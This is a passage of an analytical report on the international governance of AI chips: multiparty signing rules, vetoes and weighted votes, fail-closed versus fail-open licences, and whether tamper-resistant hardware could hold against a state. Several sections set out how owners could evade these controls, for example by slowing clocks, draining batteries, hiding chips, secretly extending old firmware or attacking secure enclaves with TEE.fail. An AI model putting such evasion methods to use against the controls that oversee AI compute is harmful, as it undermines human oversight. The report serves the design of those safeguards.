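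Companies own most of the chips and understand them best. Aarne and Petrie think some large multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. But a company would be voting on its own products or those of its competitors, and its home government might be able to dictate its vote.

Gomes argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement, and that civil society organizations should have formal seats in the oversight system. These organizations could read the audit logs and challenge decisions before an independent review body, without having to guard a key that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

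### A few approvers, each with a veto

Aarne and Petrie analyze a system in which a small set of major states or blocs must all sign a rule change. They argue that a rule every approver accepts is likely to address a danger they all recognize, and unlikely to serve one group's political goals. They also expect powerful states to insist on this arrangement. Any state without a veto can be outvoted, so each one that mattered to the agreement would bargain for a veto, even if negotiations began with a different voting system.

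A larger and more varied set of approvers protects better against abuse but makes new restrictions harder to pass. Suppose five governments are considering a limit on some type of training, and each would support it only if it believed the chance of a disaster was at least 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 30%, respectively. If all five must sign, the limit passes only when they believe the risk is at least 30%. If four must sign, the threshold is 10%, and if three must sign, it is 5%. Adding a sixth government to the unanimous group could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is why Aarne and Petrie say that the most risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk the whole system accepts.

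When signatures are needed to permit something, a unanimity rule lets any one signatory block it. If all five must approve a training run, a government that objects to a 1% risk can stop it. The same government could block any loosening of an existing rule. Unanimity therefore favors the rules already in force, and the first ruleset matters a great deal because it would be hard to tighten or relax later.

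Agreement also slows as the number of approvers grows. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a sensible proposal in a given round of talks, two governments would both accept it 81% of the time, five would all accept it 59% of the time, and 20 would all accept it 12% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real governments influence one another. Aarne and Petrie worry that slow agreement would be a serious problem when AI changes quickly.

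### One vote for a bloc

If the approvers are all powerful states, smaller states may see little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie propose letting the smaller states act together as one approver. The bloc would have the same veto as the United States or China, and the number of approvers would rise by only one.

The bloc would need its own voting rule. Suppose it has 30 members and signs when 16 of them agree. Fifteen refusals would then block a global rule, even if those 15 states had hardly any AI chips. If the bloc required unanimity, each member would have a global veto, and negotiations would be as slow as if all 30 were separate approvers. A simple majority seems better, but it leaves up to 14 states bound by a signature they opposed.

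A threshold signature would suit this arrangement. The 30 states could each hold a share of one private key, with any 16 shares enough to sign, and the chip would store a single public key for the bloc. But the quantum-resistant threshold scheme published in 2026 is only practical for up to six parties, so the bloc might have to give one share to each of six regional groups. Gomes proposes regional attestation authorities under organizations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. These authorities would check chips and handle disputes, not vote on rules, but similar bodies could plausibly hold a share of the key.

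The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has used group representation for decades. It has 191 member countries but only 25 executive directors, most of whom represent several countries and must cast all of their votes the same way. A country that disagrees with its group can complain, but it cannot move its votes to another director until the next election of directors.

Smaller states might also accept access to chips instead of votes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with an international agency's safeguards. The major powers would probably prefer this to sharing their vetoes, but smaller states would be accepting rules they had no part in approving.

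### When votes are unequal

The main alternative to requiring unanimous approval is to require a majority or supermajority, perhaps with some states having more votes than others. The chip's counting program would need only a small change to store a number of votes beside each public key and add that number to the tally when it found a valid signature.

If a measure needs K of N total votes, a party with at least N − K + 1 votes can block it alone, by the same reasoning as with one vote each.

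For example, 20 votes could be divided so that the United States has six, China five, the European Union four, India two, a bloc of smaller states two, and Brazil one.

| Votes required | Votes needed to block | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 7 | Nobody |
| 15 of 20 | 6 | United States |
| 16 of 20 | 5 | United States, China |
| 17 of 20 | 4 | United States, China, European Union |
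| 19 of 20 | 2 | Everyone except Brazil |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | Everyone |

Changing the threshold by one vote can decide whether a great power has a veto. China would presumably accept a threshold of 16 and refuse 15. A government could win a veto by changing either the number of votes or the threshold, so the negotiators would have to settle both together.

The number of votes a state has can also be a poor guide to its influence. A measure that needs 16 votes must have the support of the United States and China, which together have 11. The other five can come from the European Union and any one of the three smallest voters, or from all three without it. On such a measure, Brazil's one vote therefore gives it as much influence as India's two.

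Weighted voting can give one member a veto even if the rules don't explicitly grant one, as happens at the IMF. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes there, and the most important decisions, such as changing members' financial quotas, need 85%. This makes the United States the only country that can block these decisions alone.

A state with six votes could spread them among six independent representatives, each with a separate key. Aarne and Petrie note that the representatives could vote differently from one another, but expect states to make them vote as a bloc. Keeping the six keys in six ministries might still be worthwhile as protection against theft.

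A weighted system could also include companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes a rule-setting body for generative AI in which states together would have twice as many votes as non-state members. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying private AI developers were based there.

Suppose the members include ten companies with one vote each, of which six are American, three Chinese and one French. The states would then have 20 votes, with 12 for the United States, six for China and two for France. If a measure needed 20 of the 30 votes, 11 would be enough to block it. The American government could do that alone, while the Chinese government and all three Chinese companies would have only nine votes together. Each American company counts twice, through its own vote and by increasing its government's share.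 SCSP suggests that advisory committees of academic and civil society experts could balance the private companies, but advisers would not change the distribution of votes.

### Coalitions against one state

In the 20-vote example, if a measure needs 14 votes, the parties other than the United States together have exactly enough to pass it. They could approve a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by American companies. Aarne and Petrie suggest governments might do this over a political quarrel or to force a leading developer state to share its technology, and they see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules.

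A rule could restrict only American companies without mentioning the United States. A limit of 200,000 chips per cluster would do this if only American companies had larger clusters. The governments that passed it might sincerely believe that very large clusters were dangerous, and a chip would have no way to distinguish a safety rule from an attack on a competitor.

Raising the requirement to 15 votes would protect the United States, but China could still be outvoted because everyone else would have exactly 15 votes combined. At 16 votes, the others could still outvote the European Union. Only unanimity would fully protect every voter, but it would again let the most risk-tolerant approver block new rules.

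Some people may regard the power to outvote one state as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie point out that a supermajority could use it to stop a single country from becoming too powerful. Governments might accept this if they were unsure enough which of them would be the target. That seems unlikely at the moment, because one country has three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and can easily guess that it would be the target.

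A baseline ruleset would make losing a vote less damaging, since a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to the uses that are always allowed. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major power for long if the baseline excluded frontier research.

Vetoes protect only the governments that have them. If the United States and China were the only approvers, they could agree on a rule that allowed their existing models and prevented anyone else from training comparable ones. Countries without a veto would be safe from such a deal only as long as the two powers distrusted each other.

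### The veto as an aim

So far the veto has been a means of protecting states from unfair rules. It could also apply to frontier development, so that nobody could train a more powerful model without the consent of every major power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that vetoes in other fields have sometimes blocked progress toward the goals they were meant to serve. In AI, a government could refuse to approve a training run intended to produce better safety tools because it wanted a trade concession.

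Others have wanted rivals to have this power over each other. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two hypothetical developers, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new technology, so it gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta. The simplest example in the paper is a computer that will not run a program until several people have entered their passwords. Both institutes give up some freedom, but neither has to race out of fear that the other will act recklessly.

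Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to states. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing operating licenses. This veto would give states that were falling behind enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, though Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use it regularly. They compare it to a less explosive form of "mutual assured AI malfunction", an idea from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another from pursuing destabilizing AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

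India, for example, might refuse to approve a very large American training run unless Indian data centers could also use the finished model. FlexHEG hardware could make this bargain easier to keep by keeping the model's weights encrypted within approved chips. India could then use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the United States could not take it back.

With a general veto on computing, a dispute over one training run could interrupt ordinary services. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that advance the frontier and large new deployments of existing models. Aarne and Petrie expect the narrower veto to be harder to implement. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it would have difficulty detecting a new method that produced a much better model from the same amount of computation.

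One proposal would separate the chips used for AI research from those that run finished models. Research chips would need continuing consent from every party, while the other chips would have a baseline ruleset that prevented research but kept essential services going. The same hardware can usually do both jobs, so the separation would depend on firmware that the owner could not change.

Whether the mutual veto is a defect depends largely on how dangerous frontier AI is. If a new model would mostly bring better medicine and software, one government could deprive everybody of those benefits for selfish reasons. If it might cause a global catastrophe, requiring consent from the countries that would share the consequences seems much more reasonable. But governments would have to give one another the veto before they agreed on how dangerous the models were.

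A chip that requires every approver's signature gives each approver a stricter veto than the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have. A substantive Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it, but a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. China and Russia abstained on the 2011 resolution authorizing force in Libya, and it passed. The chip's approvers can't abstain in this way, because a missing signature blocks a measure whether a government objects, hasn't decided, or would prefer not to support it publicly.

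Letting a measure take effect unless somebody signed an objection would be a difficult way to add abstention, because the chip's owner could withhold the objection, just as it could withhold a stop order. The chip would need signed evidence that nobody had objected, and the governments would have to decide whom they trusted to sign it.

### What the proposals specify

Most proposals for international control of AI name the members but give few details about how they would vote. MIRI's draft is much more specific. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree on any action the Council initiated, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that did the daily work. MIRI's researchers keep the Council small so that the agreement is easier to change. The Council could invite other governments to its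 debates and admit more members later.

The draft also requires the United States and China to approve individual training runs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some exceptions, and leaves those below 10²² FLOP alone. Between these limits, inspectors from both countries must be on site and give written approval before training begins. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. If a Brazilian university wanted to use 10²³ FLOP to train a model in São Paulo, its own government would have to report the plan, but the required approval would come from American and Chinese inspectors.

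Written approvals do not require special chips, but someone has to make sure the university waits for them. MIRI's draft calls for starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips and developing on-chip controls later.

In an emergency, the head of MIRI's technical body could change the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A flexHEG could implement this by accepting the technical body's signature on a 30-day parameter file and requiring the American and Chinese signatures for anything longer. The firmware would also have to reject repeated 30-day files, or the technical body could keep an emergency limit in place indefinitely without the Council's consent.

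*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" proposal, gives several institutions a role but does not settle who would control them. An international body would set limits and oversee firmware, and a national regulator or treaty body would issue operating licenses. Trained models could remain encrypted until an oversight body released the decryption key, and more advanced versions might require several parties to release it jointly.

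The same proposal could reduce the number of contentious votes by having an expert panel meet regularly to revise the computation limit, guided by tests of what models can do. If a model reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model had needed, the panel could lower the limit accordingly. Governments might find it easier to agree once on the tests and the adjustment formula than to vote on every new limit. They would still have to choose the experts, and Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use.

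The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would pause AI development when AI safety institutes determined that the risks, including loss of control over AI, had become unacceptable. Governments would agree on the consequences in advance, so they would not have to negotiate a pause in the middle of a crisis. If several countries had safety institutes, the treaty would also need a voting rule for them. The most cautious institute could stop development everywhere if one finding were enough, while the least worried could block a pause if all of them had to agree.

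The governments that hold the first keys will have a lasting advantage because they will control who can become an approver. Under MIRI's draft, China and the United States would presumably both have to agree before India could join the Executive Council. India could then veto its own removal and the admission of a fourth member. The two founders would therefore have good reason to delay adding members, and other states would do well to demand their keys before the first chips ship.

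## Whether a chip should stop or keep running when approval does not arrive

An approver can change what happens to a chip by doing nothing. Suppose a data center runs on weekly licenses that need signatures from three of five governments, and only two have signed when the old licenses expire. The chips will stop if their designers made them fail-closed, or keep running if they made them fail-open.

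Published proposals mostly assume that a chip would fail closed in some form, but they don't specify the details. O'Gara and colleagues write that a chip with an expired license would shut down or run at reduced capacity, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns.

### Four reasons for a missing signature

The third signature might be missing because of a technical failure, such as a cable cut by a ship's anchor or a crashed signing computer. In that case, the government would be willing to sign once its engineers had fixed the problem.

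Approval might also fail to arrive because a government has lost its key. Bruce Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, so the association had to throw out the election. It then reran the vote and allowed any two trustees to decrypt the result.

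In a deadlock, the approvers all want to renew something but can't agree on the terms. Until July 2023, the UN Security Council authorized aid deliveries from Turkey into northwest Syria for fixed periods. According to the United Nations, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend the mandate for nine months the day after it expired, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia's own draft would also have kept the crossing open, but Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) records that only Russia and China voted for it. The authorization lapsed although both sides had proposed renewing it. AP's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* (2023) describes the operation as vital to a region of 4.1 million people.

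Finally, a government might deliberately refuse because it wants the chips to stop, perhaps after their owner failed an audit.

All four causes leave the chip with too few valid signatures, so it cannot distinguish between them. A government could send a signed refusal, but the owner could withhold it and blame a broken cable. A signed message telling the chips to keep running during an outage would amount to an approval, and the same outage could block it.

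Ordinary commercial products can treat these cases differently with little risk. According to Clavister's *What happens when a NetWall license expires?*, the company's firewalls check their licenses over the internet every four hours. A firewall locks down if the check fails, but keeps running for up to two weeks if it can't reach the license server. A customer who abused this grace period would gain two weeks of firewall service. In the same time, the owner of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the five governments' proposed limit of 3 × 10²⁵.

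### Measuring expiry

A chip has to measure elapsed time to know when an approval has expired. The obvious choice is a clock inside the sealed enclosure. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by around 20 parts per million, or less than three minutes over 90 days, so normal drift hardly matters. But an attacker who slowed the clock to half speed would make a 90-day approval last 180 days.

The clock also has to run while the chip is switched off, which requires a battery. If the battery dies, the chip can't determine how long it was off. Resuming from the last recorded time would let an owner extend an approval by draining the battery. Treating the approval as expired would prevent this, but a worn-out battery would then stop an honest owner's chip. The approvers could reset the clock with a signed message giving the correct time, but that message might also fail to arrive.

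A cycle counter needs no battery, but owners can save unused cycles by switching their chips off. A state that saved a month of cycles on 100,000 H100s could later perform about 10²⁶ FLOP under an approval that everyone else had forgotten.

In Petrie's firmware design, the chip loses any partly used allowance when it powers down. Keeping it safely would require rewritable memory that outsiders could not alter. The loss prevents owners from saving an allowance by switching the chip off, but they also lose some of their approved time in every power cut. Chips with Petrie's later off-switch also lose their allowance when they power down, but the off-switch's security blocks count operations, so an owner might preserve most of an allowance by leaving the chips on and idle.

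Tampering with the counter is another risk. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if their readings differ. Ansari reports that H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption, which might provide the readings to compare. A faulty sensor could still shut down a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

### The case for stopping

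The main argument for fail-closed chips, which stop when approval does not arrive, is that an owner gains nothing by blocking messages. The same argument is behind expiring licenses. Approvers also don't need to find the chips or prove what their owner is doing with them.

A fail-closed design also gets owners to install security patches, which is one reason CNAS favors blocking chips with outdated firmware. If unpatched chips kept running, owners who wanted to exploit a vulnerability would be the least likely to install the patch for it.

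Stopping chips when approval does not arrive can harm people who haven't broken any rules. A hospital that uses AI chips to read scans, or a factory that uses them to control machinery, could lose these systems because two distant governments disagreed about something else. Petrie's off-switch could also prolong the effects of a power cut. If a storm briefly cut both the electricity and the network, the hospital's chips would have no allowance when the power returned and could not request a new one until the network was repaired.

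Large training runs are also easy to disrupt because many chips have to work in step. If one in 10,000 chips failed to receive its license, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about ten chips at each renewal. The operator would need spares and might have to restart the run from its last saved copy.

With a fail-closed system, enemies could also idle a country's data centers without going near them, by disabling the computers that sign the licenses. The more signatures a license needs, the fewer of those computers they have to disable.

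### The case for continuing

A fail-open design removes that target. An attack on the signing computers, a lost key or a quarrel between governments would leave every chip running. To stop one, the approvers would have to agree on a stop order and deliver it. If licenses needed four of five signatures, two governments could shut down a data center by refusing to sign, but they couldn't do so if the same rule applied to stop orders instead.

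However, under fail-open, the chip's owner can block the order by disconnecting the cable, and an owner planning a forbidden training run has the strongest reason to do so. Owners could block rule changes the same way, so every update would in effect be voluntary.

Fail-open is more reasonable when people can respond to missing attestations. If a data center stopped sending them, other governments could demand an inspection or threaten sanctions while its chips kept running. Enforcement would work this way anyway under a verification-only agreement. This approach depends on the governments knowing where the data center is and being able to pressure its owner, so it would do little about smuggled chips.

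### The odds of getting enough signatures

Honest failures stop a fail-closed chip much more often when it needs many signatures. Suppose five governments are willing to sign, and each is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all five at once is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

If four signatures are enough, any one government can be missing. Each of those five possibilities has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, and together they raise the chance of approval to about 98%. If three are enough, any of ten pairs can be missing, and the chance rises to 99.9%. With one attempt a week, a five-of-five rule would fail about 12 times a year, a four-of-five rule about once a year, and a three-of-five rule about once in 17 years.

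Repeated attempts make approval much less likely to fail when outages are short. If an owner has seven days to collect the signatures and each day's outages are independent, the chance that a particular government is unreachable on all seven is less than one in a billion. Outages would then almost never block approval, even if every government had to sign.

War and sanctions invalidate the assumption that governments fail independently. Suppose three of the governments belong to an alliance and all stop signing during the same 5% of the time, while the other two still fail independently. The results change even though each government is as reliable as before.

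| Signatures required | Approval if failures are independent | Approval if three governments fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 95% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 95% |

Failures become about 43 times as common under the three-of-five rule, because the alliance is now large enough to block approval and its members all stop approving at the same time. Under unanimity, failures become slightly less common than before, because the allies' absences overlap instead of falling on different days.

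The 5% could also consist of one dispute lasting two and a half years out of 50, and seven days of repeated attempts would not outlast it. Sanctions might stop licenses for one country's chips while everyone else's arrived normally. A war could also cut the data center's own connection, leaving it unable to reach any of the five governments. If that connection works 99% of the time, no voting rule can raise the chance of an immediate approval above 99%.

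The risk from lost keys can be calculated similarly, but the failure may be permanent. If each of the five governments had a 1% chance per year of losing its key and every backup, the chance of at least one loss during a chip's five-year life would be about 22%. One loss would disable a five-of-five system. The chance of at least two losses, enough to disable a four-of-five system, would be about 2%, and the chance of at least three would be about 0.1%.

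### Buying time

The easiest way to keep chips running through a short outage is to make licenses last longer. Petrie recommends a validity period of perhaps several days, so that operators have time to restore communication. An owner who renewed a 14-day license every week would always have at least seven days left.

The disadvantage is that the chips also keep running for that long after the approvers decide to stop them. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. With nine days left on their licenses, they could train a model from scratch past the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP limit. So governments worried about frontier training would want licenses of about a week or less for a cluster this large, while a hospital would reasonably prefer a year.

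Emergency delivery avoids this trade-off because every signature is still required. Petrie suggests satellite links or physically transporting storage devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise describes delivering licenses on a physical drive to chips with no internet connection. If each of 100,000 chips had 1,000 security blocks, their nonces would take up 1.6 gigabytes and one government's signatures, at 64 bytes each, would take up 6.4 gigabytes, so both would fit on a cheap memory stick.

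A courier would have to carry the nonces out and bring the licenses back. If the chips lost power in the meantime, they would generate new nonces, and the licenses would not work. The firmware design allows governments to issue licenses in advance, so an inspector could keep a sealed reserve near the data center. But a government that later wanted to stop the chips would have to recover the reserve first. Emergency delivery also would not help if a government had lost its key or didn't want to sign.

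Baker and colleagues describe a way to avoid depending on foreign signatures. A small, known set of the owner's chips would sign the licenses, and the other side would monitor all communication with them. A foreign government could no longer stop a data center by withholding a signature. Any hidden chips would have to request licenses through the monitored channel, so the other side would see a forbidden expansion but could not block it. Saboteurs might attack the signing chips to cut off the owner's licenses, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure locations.

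### Extending the old rules

For rulesets that expire, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring fewer approvals to extend the current firmware than to change it. Suppose version 12 expires on 30 June, and version 13 needs signatures from all five governments but an extension needs only three. If the governments have not agreed on version 13 by the end of June, any three of them could extend version 12 until 30 September. Under a comparable rule in the Security Council, the 13 members who wanted to continue the Syrian aid operation could have continued it.

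This prevents one government from using the threat of a worldwide shutdown to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie think the threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had broken the locks on its own chips, since they would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

But extensions reduce the pressure to resolve a deadlock. A government that prefers version 12 can reject every proposed replacement, as long as two others keep extending the old version. If version 12 has a security hole, extending it leaves the hole unpatched. Extensions apply only to the ruleset, so a chip that needs a separate operating license would still stop without one.

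A government could also agree to new rules and secretly extend the old ones. Suppose one signature is enough for an extension. In April, all five governments sign version 13, with its lower training limit. One of them also signs a three-month extension of version 12 and sends it only to its own data centers. The extension has a valid signature, so the chips there keep applying the old limit, and they have no way to detect that version 13 exists.

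### When two approvals conflict

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder. Two groups of k approvers out of n are certain to overlap only when k is greater than n/2, as with two contradictory updates.

Two groups drawn from the same n signers must share at least as many members as the sum of their sizes minus n. If new firmware needs four of five signatures and an extension needs one, the two groups may have no signer in common. A government that voted against version 13 could then keep extending version 12 for its own chips without breaking any promise. If an extension needed two signatures, at least one of its signers would also have approved version 13.

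Overlap prevents a conflict only if a member of both groups refuses to sign twice. Once all five governments have signed version 13, a three-signature extension requires three of them to break their word. That is reasonably good protection, but three governments could also block an honest extension and threaten to let every chip lock down. If extensions required four signatures, a secret one would need four dishonest governments, but only two would be needed to block an honest one and make the same threat. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three blocs with a majority rule for extensions, where any two could threaten a shutdown to make demands of the third.

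Governments could instead look for old firmware. Chips would attest to the version they were running, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to version 12 after installing version 13. This would work well for chips whose location everyone knew. But a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and so couldn't attest. If it hid 20,000 H100s out of a million, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP during a 90-day extension, twice the new limit.

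Aarne and Petrie's other remedy is the signing device that numbers or dates everything it signs. Suppose India's device had signed version 13 to replace version 12 on 1 July. If an official then tried to use it to extend version 12 until 30 September, the device would detect the conflicting dates and not sign.

Backup keys would make conflicting signatures harder to prevent. A spare device with the same key but an older record could sign an extension that the main device had refused. The devices would have to share their records, or the spare would have to stay locked until the main one was provably out of use, and either safeguard would make it harder to recover from an ordinary accident.

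The rule would also need exceptions. Suppose the governments extended version 12 in good faith until 30 September, then agreed on version 13 in July. A device that refused every overlap would make them wait until the extension expired to introduce the new limit. To avoid that delay, the device would have to let version 13 replace version 12 early and ensure that no chip stayed on the old version.

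### Computing that never needs permission

A baseline ruleset makes a fail-closed design less harsh by letting chips keep doing some permitted work when approval does not arrive. Slowing all work equally would be a poor baseline rule, because a chip running at 1% speed might be useless to a hospital that needs an answer in seconds, while a developer willing to wait could still perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day with 100,000 such chips.

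Petrie and colleagues suggest letting small clusters run anything. If the maximum were 256 H100s, a cluster of that size would need more than nine years to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of its rated speed. The guarantee processors would have to confirm each cluster's size and limit its connection to the outside world. Otherwise, about 400 of them could work together as one cluster of 100,000 chips.

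With a limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data, a hospital could send a great deal of text, but moving a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days. Researchers are looking for ways to train models over slow connections, so a limit that works now might be too generous in five years, and the governments would have no reliable way to tighten it.

They could also sign particular models as safe and let chips run them at any scale. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips running finished models might then operate without a license, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models. A failure to renew a license, whatever the reason, would not affect chips that operate without one.

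These approvals would be permanent. If scientists discovered in 2030 that a model approved in 2027 could help design a pathogen, the governments couldn't withdraw their permission. Petrie and colleagues also warn that letting individual states approve models for themselves could undermine the international rules. Requiring several signatures would reduce that risk, but it would create another opportunity for deadlock, which might leave a hospital with an outdated model.

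Unfixable bugs are another reason not to make the baseline too generous. If a flaw let 100,000 networked chips pass as hundreds of separate small clusters, an owner could let its licenses lapse on purpose and train a large model. Refusing a license would then free the owner from the rules instead of stopping the chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that a very restrictive baseline, on the other hand, would be almost the same as having none.

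Aarne and Petrie think governments might not need a separate way to extend old firmware if the baseline covers most uses outside research. An expired ruleset would then interrupt AI development, while most other services would continue. However, they expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early flexHEGs, so the first systems may have to operate without one.

### Different defaults for research and deployment

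The case for separating research chips from those that run finished models depends on the cost of a mistake. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, wrongly stopping 100,000 research chips for a day would cost $4.8 million. If one missing approval in 100 involved an attempt to evade the rules, stopping would be worthwhile on average when a day of evasion caused more than about $475 million in harm. Governments that feared a catastrophe from frontier AI would probably choose to stop the chips.

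A hospital running an approved model on 256 chips is nearly the opposite case. Letting the chips run for a day without permission would add little danger, and wrongly shutting them down could lead to deaths. It makes sense for research chips to be fail-closed and for deployment chips to keep running under a baseline that prevents research.

A research chip could switch to deployment automatically when its license expired. An unfinished training run would stop, but the chip could still help serve approved models. Switching back would need new approval, because otherwise owners would keep their chips in the deployment category and move them to research whenever they liked.

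The separation between training and deployment chips would still be incomplete, because developers can use finished models to generate training data. Deployment chips could therefore do part of the work for a new model while appearing to answer ordinary requests. Limiting how many answers a customer could collect might help, but it would also restrict legitimate businesses with heavy workloads.

Essential services sometimes depend on research chips too. If a hospital's approved model began recommending wrong doses, engineers might have to retrain it on research chips, and the governments would have to approve both the training and the repaired model. If the governments deadlocked, the hospital's chips would keep running, but its doctors would have to use the faulty model or work without one.

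## Whether the hardware could hold against a state

Every voting rule and fallback described so far assumes that the chip runs its program as written. Counting signatures is easy, and ordinary software has done it for years. Making a chip enforce the count is much harder when the chip sits in a building owned by the government it is meant to restrain. If that government's engineers can make the chip skip the check, they don't need to forge any signatures, and requiring all five signatures instead of just one doesn't make the check harder to skip.

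Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to defeat a secret project with no government behind it. Such a project would have perhaps a billion dollars and try to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend up to $100,000 per chip. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a separate, more ambitious goal in the paper.

Petrie and Aarne expect a state's methods to depend on whether it needs to stay hidden. A state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply might involve hundreds of specialists. One that has openly abandoned an agreement could use thousands and wouldn't care what evidence they left. Licenses and enforced rulesets need stronger hardware than verification does because they have to survive both kinds of attack.

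### How ready the parts are

Ansari reviewed the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026 and engineering work on hardware security, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, splitting some mechanisms into easier and harder versions. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms are concepts that there is no clear way to build. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

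Most of the mechanisms a treaty would need ranked near the bottom for readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are available now but are of little use for checking a rival state's own data centers. On-chip metering, proofs of training and hardware off-switches all still need research and development, and multiparty approval of training runs is speculative. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it suits a treaty well and governments could start it today.

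The ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, without an expert panel, and secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along. The lowest rating seems harsh if it refers to the signature check alone, but it is fair for the whole system, which also needs hardware that enforces the check and institutions to run it. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated a flexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

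### The program and the firmware

Outsiders can examine a short counting program line by line and perhaps prove mathematically that it does what it should. Aarne and Petrie expect a guarantee processor's firmware and logical design to be much easier to verify in this way than its physical defenses.

The rules that the processor enforces are harder to get right. To apply a training limit, the processor has to recognize training. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to fool it. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work. Even 95% is low for an automatic lock, because a 5% error rate at a data center running 10,000 jobs a day would mean 500 daily mistakes, many of which could interrupt legitimate work.

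An attacker can also leave the program alone and change what surrounds it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a hidden device that joins two clusters meant to be separate. An attacker might get around the off-switch by rewriting a workload to use only the parts of the chip that have no security block. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and making sure that several blocks guard every path.

Firmware loads the rules. Secure boot should reject any firmware without the right signatures, but a well-known attack disturbs the chip's power supply while the chip checks them, so that a failed check looks like a success. Designers can make the chip repeat the check. Petrie's off-switch goes further, because the attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits. But Ansari doubts that the tiny circuits Petrie proposes leave enough room for defenses against power disturbances and side channels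 (leaks of secret information through power use or timing).

### What happened to commercial protections

The closest products on the market to a flexHEG use confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator and produce signed attestations of what the machine ran. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats these protections using a device attached to a server's memory. SecurityWeek reported that it worked against the latest Intel and AMD versions and broke the attestations of Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on those processors. The attack is cheap and simple, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), although the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. A data center's owner already has that control,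 whereas an outsider would have to break in to get it.

For an agreement between states, false attestations may be worse than stolen data. A government that could produce them might certify that its chips had served approved models all month when they had been training a new one.

Intel (2025) responded to the research by repeating that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same view. This is reasonable for cloud customers, who mostly worry about hackers and other customers. Although *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in well-guarded data centers are safer because an attacker has to install the device in person, the guards might work for the attacker in an arms-control agreement.

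*TEE Anchor* explains that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, a weakness that only new hardware can fix. An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

These results are strong evidence against relying on existing products to restrain a state. They are weaker evidence against a flexHEG, because its design puts the memory inside the secure enclosure with the chip. To attach anything to the memory, an attacker would first have to get through the enclosure without setting off its defenses.

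### Sealing a chip that gets hot

Companies have made tamper-resistant casings for decades, mainly to protect the small processors that hold cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

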